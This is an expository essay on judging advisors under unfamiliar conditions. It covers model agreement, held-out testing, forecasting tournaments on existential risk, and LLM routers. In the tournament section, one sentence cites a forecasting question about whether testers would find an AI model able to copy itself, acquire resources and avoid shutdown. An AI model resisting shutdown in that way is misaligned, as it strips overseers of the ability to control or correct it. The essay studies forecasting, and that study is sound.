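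That rise in disagreement is a useful warning, and it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. When two advisors disagree, at least one is wrong, so two advisors who disagree on 51% of questions have an average error rate of at least 25%. The classifiers' actual average error rate was about 74%. Disagreement therefore gives a minimum error rate but not a maximum, because even advisors who agree on everything could all be wrong.

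In practice, agreement between models is often informative, but it can mislead. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimated neural networks' accuracy on new data from how often they agreed on that data, and found that this worked well on many datasets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and nine others on 29 datasets, using 1,444 models in total. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for an exactly reversed one. Agreement scored 0.996 on a fresh collection of ordinary photographs, but −0.637 on tissue samples from a new hospital and −0.530 on a subgroup of chest X-rays. In those two cases, the models that agreed most with the others tended to be the least accurate.

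Yu and colleagues suspect that the ranking methods failed because the models shared the same shortcuts. In one set of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. When the researchers formed groups without such a misleading correlation, the ranking methods worked again. An advisor's confidence in its own answer has a similar weakness. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that passing a question on whenever the first model is unsure works well in many ordinary tasks. It can fail when conditions change, because confidence that was reliable on the old cases may not be reliable on the new ones.

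### When rankings carry over

Some large experiments suggest that old scores can still be a useful guide under new conditions. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on familiar data and under many kinds of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is now given. When they plotted the models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, using rescaled axes, the points for most shifts lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation on satellite images from later years, and for more than 99% on several new collections of photographs. Accuracy usually fell, but models that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on new data too. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*.

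It also appears in current language models. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (2026), Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues gave 20 models the same questions in different languages. Accuracy in the other languages followed accuracy in the source language, usually English, and a straight line fitted to the two accounted for over 94% of the variation. The larger of two OpenAI models, for example, answered 25% of one set of translated questions correctly, and the smaller one 18%. By the researchers' measure, the two carried knowledge from one language to another equally well, and the larger model scored higher because it knew more to begin with. That is enough reason for someone choosing between them to prefer the larger one.

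These results seem to conflict with those for the 50 image classifiers, but those classifiers were practically tied on ordinary photographs, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models with very different scores. D'Amour and colleagues also trained a larger classifier on far more images, which scored 86% on ordinary photographs against 76% for the smaller one. It stayed ahead on every altered set they report, including pixelated images (56% against 20%) and objects in unusual settings (52% against 26%). A ten-point lead can therefore hold under a change that reorders models a tenth of a point apart. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports an intermediate case, in which two methods predicted whether a language model would answer correctly. The method that was slightly ahead on familiar kinds of question lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

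Even so, the pattern fails badly under some shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models that scored 95% at detecting tumors in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mostly in how they stained and imaged the tissue.

Work since 2025 has raised two further doubts. One is that averages hide reversals, where the models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on some group of new cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used datasets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the new data. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's account of this research, reports that chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy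 did worse on patients with an enlarged heart. Because the researchers looked for reversals on purpose, their figures don't show how likely a randomly chosen new case is to fall in such a group. But someone diagnosing a single patient cares about a model's accuracy on that patient's group rather than its average accuracy.

The other doubt is that most standard test sets probably contain no shift that breaks the misleading features models rely on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, prove that a strong positive correlation should not appear under such a shift, yet most standard test sets show one. If this is right, the correlation is good evidence about new cameras, years and languages, but weak evidence about changes that reverse an old regularity. The paper's 2026 version suggests building better tests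 from natural upheavals, such as a pandemic.

The line also describes advisors that learned in similar ways, and it may not hold between a machine and a person. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that image models usually beat people on near-normal pictures, but people often did better once heavy blurring had removed the fine detail. With two other distortions, the order stayed largely the same even when the pictures became much harder. So the chooser still needs to know which feature the change removes and which advisor depends on it.

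### What the advisor could have learned

Human experts often can't say which features they rely on, but the chooser can ask whether they had any chance to learn the right ones. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions under pressure, address this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice, with good feedback, in which to learn those cues. Firefighting can meet both conditions, but picking individual stocks and forecasting politics decades ahead mostly do not. They also warn that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions aren't met.

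People can check these conditions without any scores, so the conditions are useful for new questions. Experience may carry over when only the inputs are unfamiliar, as when a firefighter enters a new type of building where fire behaves as it did elsewhere. If the link between cues and outcomes has changed, nobody has practiced under the new one, and long experience may even be a handicap. If outcomes take decades, even an expert with a long career lacks feedback. But the conditions apply only to intuition, so an astronomer who calculates the date of an eclipse from known laws doesn't need to have practiced on that eclipse.

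The advisor can also change while the task stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. In the early morning they correctly cleared 83% of the cases without cancer, but by late morning only 72%. A record averaged over the whole day would not show this 11-point drop, which had nothing to do with the patients.

### Removing a whole kind of past case

The most useful test uses past questions to recreate the problem of choosing an advisor for a new kind of question. Someone choosing an advisor sorts past questions by kind, sets one kind aside, picks the advisor with the best record on the rest, and checks how that advisor did on the kind set aside. Repeating this for each kind shows how often and how badly past scores would have misled them. Ordinary testing sets questions aside at random, so they resemble the remaining ones, and the test shows only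 whether the advisor's record was due to luck.

In the earlier example of calm and turbulent periods, a chooser who set aside the 200 questions from turbulent periods would pick A, and A would then make 10 more errors than B on those questions. A chooser who set aside the 800 questions from calm periods would pick B, and B would make 210 more errors than A on those. The record leads to the wrong choice both times, but the second choice adds far more errors, so the test should measure the number of extra errors as well as whether the choice was right.

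D'Amour and colleagues applied the same idea to ten identically built programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared two of the programs closely. Both programs' predicted probabilities matched the outcomes about equally well on the four types of camera in the training data. The two behaved quite differently on a fifth type that had been kept out of training, a difference that no random sample of photographs from the first four types would have revealed.

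The test can also show that a ranking holds up. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared 15 language models on 2,365 science questions, using four wordings of the instructions. A statistical procedure found 93 pairs in which one model seemed reliably better than the other, and only one of those results failed on four new wordings that the researchers wrote later. Getting every model's rank right at once was much harder. When the procedure used only two of the original wordings, its results for all the ranks together held on the other two in at most two of the six possible splits.

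Whoever is choosing has to settle on a selection rule before looking at the cases set aside. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unfamiliar data is incomplete without such a rule. When they compared methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, careful ordinary training did as well as techniques designed for unfamiliar data. Selection can also be unreliable when the group of cases is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a wide search among model settings can turn up a model that gets two rare cases right by chance. Models the researchers chose using a few rare cases did much worse later, and sometimes the choice itself was wrong.

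The strength of this test depends on how many kinds of question it covers, not how many questions. If a chooser sets aside five kinds and the choice holds up for all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With twenty kinds and no failures, the limit is 14%. Even these figures assume that the new case is like another random draw from the same stock of kinds.

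If the new case is unlike all the kinds set aside, the test cannot show whether the choice will hold. An advisor that does well on a camera, hospital or year that the chooser set aside has shown that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the other cameras, hospitals or years. It may still depend on something that every past case had in common. For example, the rating agencies assumed that house prices would behave much as they had for two decades. If they had set aside any few of those years and checked the assumption against them, the check would probably have confirmed it.

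## Superforecasters and specialists on questions without precedent

Researchers have run a similar test on people. They selected the best forecasters on mostly short-run political and economic questions, and later asked them and subject specialists about AI progress, new climate technology and human extinction. The first answers were in by mid-2025.

### How superforecasters earned their record

The Good Judgment Project was a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and could revise them until each question closed. After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in teams for the next year.

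The top 2% of thousands of forecasters will include some who were lucky, so their scores the next year are better evidence of skill than their scores the first year. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their rank. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 alone would keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in that group. The new teams, in which superforecasters could share information and correct one another, probably account for some of the difference, which would mean that their record depended partly on the conditions they worked in.

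In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger gives examples of the forecasting questions: who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a country would see protests. Most resolved within about a year, and most concerned events that had happened many times before in some form. Superforecasters are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts who had access to secrets. That comparison is weak evidence about specialists, because the questions ranged widely and nobody knows how many analysts were answering outside their own field.

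### Weighting and extremizing

The project also had to turn many forecasts into one. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with better past scores and to those who updated often, and averaged the probabilities. It then *extremized* the average, which means moving it further away from 50%. A common formula is

*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *p* is the average and *a* is a number greater than 1. Suppose a forecaster with three quarters of the weight says 80% and one with a quarter of the weight says 40%. The average is 70%. With *a* = 2, the extremized forecast is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

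Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, which is what the formula gives with *a* = 2. If the two had read the same article, 70% would already be right and *a* should be 1. In practice, people choose *a* by checking what would have worked on past questions, so its value depends on how much separate evidence forecasters had then. When everybody facing a new question relies on the same untested assumption, as the rating agencies did with house prices, extremizing makes the forecast more confident without adding evidence. If the event in the example didn't happen, extremizing from 70% to 84% would raise the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.71.

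The formula also assumes that people start from 50%, which matters a great deal for rare events. With *a* = 2, two forecasters who both say 3% produce a combined forecast of 0.1%. But if both had started from a base rate of 1% and each had found separate evidence that raised it to 3%, their combined evidence would support nearly 9%. There is no agreed starting point for a question like human extinction, so extremizing could easily move the forecast in the wrong direction. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses both past performance and extremizing in one of its published forecasts. The researchers who asked superforecasters about extinction reported plain medians.

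### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director. From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. All 169 estimated the probability of human extinction, which the institute defined as a population below 5,000, and of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. They also answered some shorter-term questions.

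The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged these into mixed teams, and participants revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and those whose teammates found their arguments most useful won cash prizes.

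The median forecasts for 2100 differed widely:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

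Karger had wondered whether experts would give higher estimates for everything. The row on natural causes shows that they didn't for asteroids and similar events, where the geological record gives everyone roughly the same base rate. The groups' forecasts diverged on questions where no such record exists.

Months of argument changed the forecasts little. The AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, and Karger warns against giving the change much weight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for confirming evidence once they no longer risk being proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried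 about AI made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range.

The probability estimates are unreliable. Hardly anyone has studied how well people distinguish a 1% chance from one in a million. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters and experts were probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody measured by how much.

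Who took part also matters. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. They also noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people see extinction as a major concern. There was some selection among the superforecasters too. Three told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were plainly wrong about the risks.

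Since nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from knowing one another's opinions rather than from forecasting skill.

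### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were nearly equal in accuracy on these questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real and scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

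Although the two groups nearly tied overall, they differed on AI. Both expected much slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters, who had the forecasting record, were further off. The institute looked at four outcomes: language models' scores on three benchmarks, and an AI system's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the actual result on MATH (competition problems) a probability of 9.3%, while experts gave it 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY (questions about long texts), and 2.3% and 8.6% for the Olympiad. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

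On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, though the superforecasters were closer. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

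The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. They were more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Karger notes that superforecasters have been accurate in ordinary times, but that perhaps only people at the frontier of a quickly changing field can follow it. The AI results fit that argument for trusting experts, but they would also fit a general tendency among specialists to expect big things from their own subject. The hydrogen and carbon capture results fit the second explanation better, though six outcomes are too few to decide between the two.

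Accuracy on these questions is also limited evidence that a forecaster can anticipate unprecedented events. On average, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule has a very good record on this set, even though it would have given an AI gold medal no chance. Nobody could ever observe the rule failing on human extinction, because no one would be left to check.

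The median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. There was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped to use these scores to judge the long-run forecasts, but the correlations between accuracy through 2025 and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to lean the same way.

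The most accurate participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate. Their track records therefore can't help someone choose between the higher and lower estimates, whether or not accuracy on other questions carries over to this one.

The institute compared accuracy with beliefs, so its result doesn't establish that forecasting skill fails to transfer to long-run questions. Testing for transfer would also require scores for the long-run forecasts, which won't exist until 2100. The result does count slightly against strong transfer, since people who could see further should agree with one another more than people who couldn't, and so should end up on one side. How much it counts depends on whether the scores were good enough to identify those people.

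The tournament's data probably could not rule out a modest correlation with forecasting skill. With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples. If the scores measured skill perfectly, a result near zero would leave room for only a weak relationship. But if only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, and the rest was luck on particular questions, the observed correlation would be half the true one, because it shrinks with the square root of that share. The data would then be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction. The tournament also excluded most weak forecasters from the start, and a correlation with skill is harder to detect when nearly everyone has a similar amount of it. Including the public would widen the range of skill, but it would also add people who differ from the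 participants in many other ways.

Correlated outcomes add a further difficulty, as the four AI results show. Suppose someone treats each group's figures as one person's forecasts and asks how strongly the outcomes favor the experts. On the Olympiad question, the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7. On the three benchmarks it is 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which is strong evidence. But all four depended heavily on how fast large language models improved after 2022. If they amount to one event, the ratio is only about 3. The same problem affects the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction. A slowdown in AI would have raised the scores of everyone who doubted AI progress, and the institute might then have reported that accurate forecasters worry less about extinction.

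These limits also apply to using the same data to argue that track records *do* transfer. The superforecasters' overall score was no better than the experts', so it doesn't favor them. The results on AI favor the experts, but they largely reflect one surprise and bear on only part of the argument about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully replace human labor arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, though the wording of the two questions differed slightly. So even if the superforecasters had accepted that AI was advancing quickly, the experts' estimate would still have been six times theirs.

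In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a follow-up study to find short-run questions that would settle more of the disagreement. Over eight weeks the participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty. The sceptics gave the event about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

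The two sides disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Two views like these can agree closely about the next few years. When they do, an accurate forecast for 2025 doesn't help in choosing between them, however skilled the forecaster. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve, and the epidemic models in the previous section have the same problem.

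The final outcome won't settle much either. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, an advisor who put the risk of extinction at 1% will have given survival a 99% chance, and one who put it at 6% will have given survival a 94% chance. The evidence will then favor the first advisor by a ratio of only about 1.05.

Someone deciding now can test whether the choice of group matters. Karger recommends working out the decision with each group's forecast. If the decision is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, there is no need to rank the advisors. Otherwise, the decision rests on something uncertain. For example, when the researcher Matt Clancy estimated whether faster science is worth its risks, his results depended a great deal on which group's forecasts he used.

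### Forecasts that have had 25 years to resolve

Some older forecasts have run long enough to show whether accuracy lasts, but long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Some exceptions concern slow trends. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

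Better evidence comes from questions that Tetlock put to small groups in 1988 and 1997, before the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts after 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries and groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in 1997 also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them.

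Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast their subject clearly better than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation more often. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. In both subjects, accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell about two and a half times as fast for borders.

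The proliferation specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, which is some evidence that an advantage can survive a longer horizon while the subject stays the same. But only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, openly became nuclear powers during the period. The statistical test compared 126 pairs of average scores, yet one good insight about Pakistan could improve several of those scores at once. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. It also compared specialists with educated generalists, so it provides no direct evidence about superforecasters.

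Tetlock and colleagues tried combining such forecasts with a method that starts from the base rate and moves further from it when forecasters seem to hold different information. This avoids the problem with starting from 50%. The method did best at 5 and 10 years. At 25 years, a simple average did slightly better, perhaps because specialized knowledge no longer helped and the remaining differences between forecasters were mostly noise.

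The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the following ten years, proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had occurred before 2007. Across the 10- and 25-year forecasts, the specialists would have had a worse average score (0.85) than the others (0.73). A single event would have reversed the ranking, and this will happen whenever a disaster strikes that the best forecasters had thought less likely than everyone else did. For the full century, the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%, so the choice between them makes little difference to an estimate for 2097.

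### What later answers can add

More questions would help, and the Forecasting Research Institute now asks them every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and will run through 2028. Because the same panel answers many questions, researchers can track each person's accuracy and see when people change their minds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question from the opening survey, about when AI will match human abilities in general.

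Some of the panel's questions are about events without precedent. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Another survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Several models now match them statistically on the institute's benchmark. But a single acceleration in AI could decide most of these questions at once, a weakness they share with the four from the tournament.

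The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Many such questions, on unrelated subjects, would therefore have to resolve no to offset a single yes.

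## How software chooses between AI models on unfamiliar tasks

Companies sell many language models with different strengths and prices, and a *router* is a program that uses the models' track records to pick which one answers a given prompt. Researchers can score a router's choices immediately, unlike a forecast about 2100, by comparing the chosen model's answer with the recorded answers of the other models. They can also remove the part of the track record that resembles the new prompt and see how much worse the choices become.

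### How a router uses past scores

The router starts from a large table with a row for each past prompt and a column for each model. Every cell holds a reward, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, and the cost of that answer in dollars. When a new prompt arrives, a separate program turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The simplest kind of router finds the past prompts with the closest vectors, averages each model's reward and cost over these *nearest neighbors*, and picks the model with the highest value of

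predicted reward − *λ* × predicted cost.

The factor *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily the router weighs cost against right answers. At *λ* = 20, a dollar counts as much as 20 right answers, so the router will spend up to five cents to get one more.

Here is an example with three models and five neighbors.

| Model | Right answers on the five neighbors | Average cost | Score at *λ* = 0 | Score at *λ* = 20 |
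|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | $0.020 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 4 | $0.004 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Small | 2 | $0.001 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

If cost doesn't matter, the router picks the large model. At *λ* = 20 it picks the medium model, because each extra right answer from the large model costs eight cents.

Now suppose all five neighbors were multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but the new prompt asks for a written solution. The large model gets 90% of written solutions right, and the medium model gets 30%. At the same costs, their true scores are 0.50 and 0.22, but the router still picks the medium model.

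### Removing a prompt's own benchmark

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of mistake matters, using two public collections of recorded answers. RouterBench has answers from 11 models to 34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks, and SPROUT has answers from 13 models to 43,887 prompts from six. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak by current standards. The router used 100 neighbors, and its score is the average of reward minus priced cost over 13 values of *λ* from 0 to 500.

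On familiar tasks, 95.5% of a prompt's neighbors in RouterBench and 97.3% in SPROUT came from the prompt's own benchmark, compared with about 30% under random selection. The router was therefore mostly looking up which model had done best on that benchmark. A much cruder rule, one fixed model per benchmark, scored nearly as well as the router, with 0.7212 against 0.7282 on RouterBench and 0.8097 against 0.8187 on SPROUT.

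Torti and colleagues then removed one whole benchmark at a time and routed its prompts using the records from the others. A single benchmark now supplied 78.4% of a prompt's neighbors on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT, but it was usually the wrong one. For each removed benchmark and each value of *λ*, the researchers worked out afterwards which remaining benchmark best predicted the differences between the models. That benchmark was also the main source of neighbors in only 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a benchmark at random would have succeeded in about 15 cases on each, so similarity of meaning was no better than chance overall at finding the relevant record.

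The scores fell accordingly. In the table below, "familiar" means the router had records from the prompt's own benchmark, and "removed" means it didn't. The "one best model" is the model with the best overall record on the benchmarks the router had records from.

| Rule | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, removed | SPROUT, familiar | SPROUT, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best model for every prompt | 0.6994 | 0.6618 | 0.7868 | 0.7575 |
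| Neighbors by meaning | 0.7282 | 0.6615 | 0.8187 | 0.7529 |
| Average over benchmarks, by meaning | 0.7211 | 0.7006 | 0.8093 | 0.7603 |
| Neighbors by internal state | 0.7352 | 0.7007 | 0.8206 | 0.7731 |
| Average over benchmarks, by internal state | 0.7217 | 0.7157 | 0.8096 | 0.7767 |

With the benchmark removed, consulting the neighbors was slightly worse than ignoring the prompt altogether and always using the same model.

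The other rows show two remedies that Torti and colleagues tried. One combines scores from several benchmarks. They trained a classifier to predict which benchmark a prompt comes from. When a prompt comes from none of them, the classifier splits its prediction, with perhaps 50% on one benchmark, 30% on another and 20% on a third. For each model, the router averages the overall scores on those benchmarks, weighted by these percentages. This raised the neighbor rule's score by 0.039 on RouterBench but by only 0.007 on SPROUT.

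On both collections and with both kinds of vector, the averaging rule did worse than the neighbor rule on familiar tasks but better on unfamiliar ones. So anyone who had chosen between the two rules by their record on familiar tasks would have picked the worse one for unfamiliar tasks.

The other remedy measures similarity differently. Torti and colleagues ran each prompt through most of the layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers, as the vector, without letting it write an answer. With these vectors, the neighbor rule's scores rose to 0.7007 and 0.7731. The improvement seems to come partly from matching prompts that call for the same answer format, multiple-choice or free-form. When the researchers compared prompts by meaning, 76.4% of the neighbors on RouterBench and 58.9% on SPROUT shared the new prompt's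 format. With the internal state, the shares were 99.9% and 90.2%. This is plausible because the ordinary vectors were trained for finding similar texts, while Qwen was trained to respond to instructions.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows the difference most clearly. Its neighbors came mainly from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the software compared questions by meaning, but mainly from programming tasks and open-ended questions when it compared them by internal state. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.57 with internal states. Format explains only part of the gain. When Torti and colleagues kept the ordinary vectors but excluded neighbors with the wrong format, they recovered about 92% of the gain on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT. On one of the 13 benchmarks, a set of long reasoning puzzles, comparing by internal state led to clearly worse choices.

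### Why some shifts cost little

Other tests of routers have found much smaller losses. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, also read the internal state of one model to predict whether others will answer correctly. Their pool of nine models is more recent and includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They trained the router on 4,722 science and technology questions from an exam called MMLU-Pro, and tested it on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. Its choices were right 88.15% of the time, against 88.90% for a version trained on all subjects, a loss of 0.74 points after rounding. (Two of the five other routers in the comparison lost even less, and one lost 5.7 points.)

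The same router's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, fell from 44.3% to 32.9% when Varshney and colleagues removed the exam from its training data. The router also became much worse at predicting which questions a model could answer. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, it ranked them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 88% on familiar prompts. The other routers were correct at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

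Varshney and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the router transfers between related subjects but not from ordinary exam questions to research-level ones. There are at least two other likely reasons. The humanities questions came from the same exam as the science questions and had the same multiple-choice format, which mattered so much in the RouterBench results. They were also easy for these models. When most of the pool would get a question right, a poorly chosen model will usually still answer correctly. A small loss in accuracy can therefore mean either that the router still chooses well or that its choices hardly matter. The experiment changed the subject in one case and the difficulty, format and subject in the other, so it can't separate these explanations.

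*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) compared two sizes of shift on 15 datasets and 20 small models. Its router describes each prompt by the answers to 16 questions about it, such as how many steps of reasoning it needs and how exact the answer must be. On familiar datasets, the router chose correctly 72.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single model. A router given only each prompt's broad domain, such as mathematics or code, reached 71.1%, achieving about two thirds of that gain.

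The 16-question router fell to 67.0% when Perifanis and colleagues removed one dataset at a time, and to 65.7% when they removed a whole domain. The second figure is nearly the same as the 65.6% for the domain-only router, for which the label of a removed domain was meaningless. With mathematics removed, for example, the 16 questions still described a mathematics problem accurately, but the router had no record of how any model handled such problems. In both tests it did worse than the strongest single model, which averaged 69.2% across all the datasets. That comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying it took results from every dataset.

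### Passing a question up a cascade

A router chooses a model before any has answered. A *cascade* sends the question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one only if needed, usually when the first model's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any answer) falls below a threshold.

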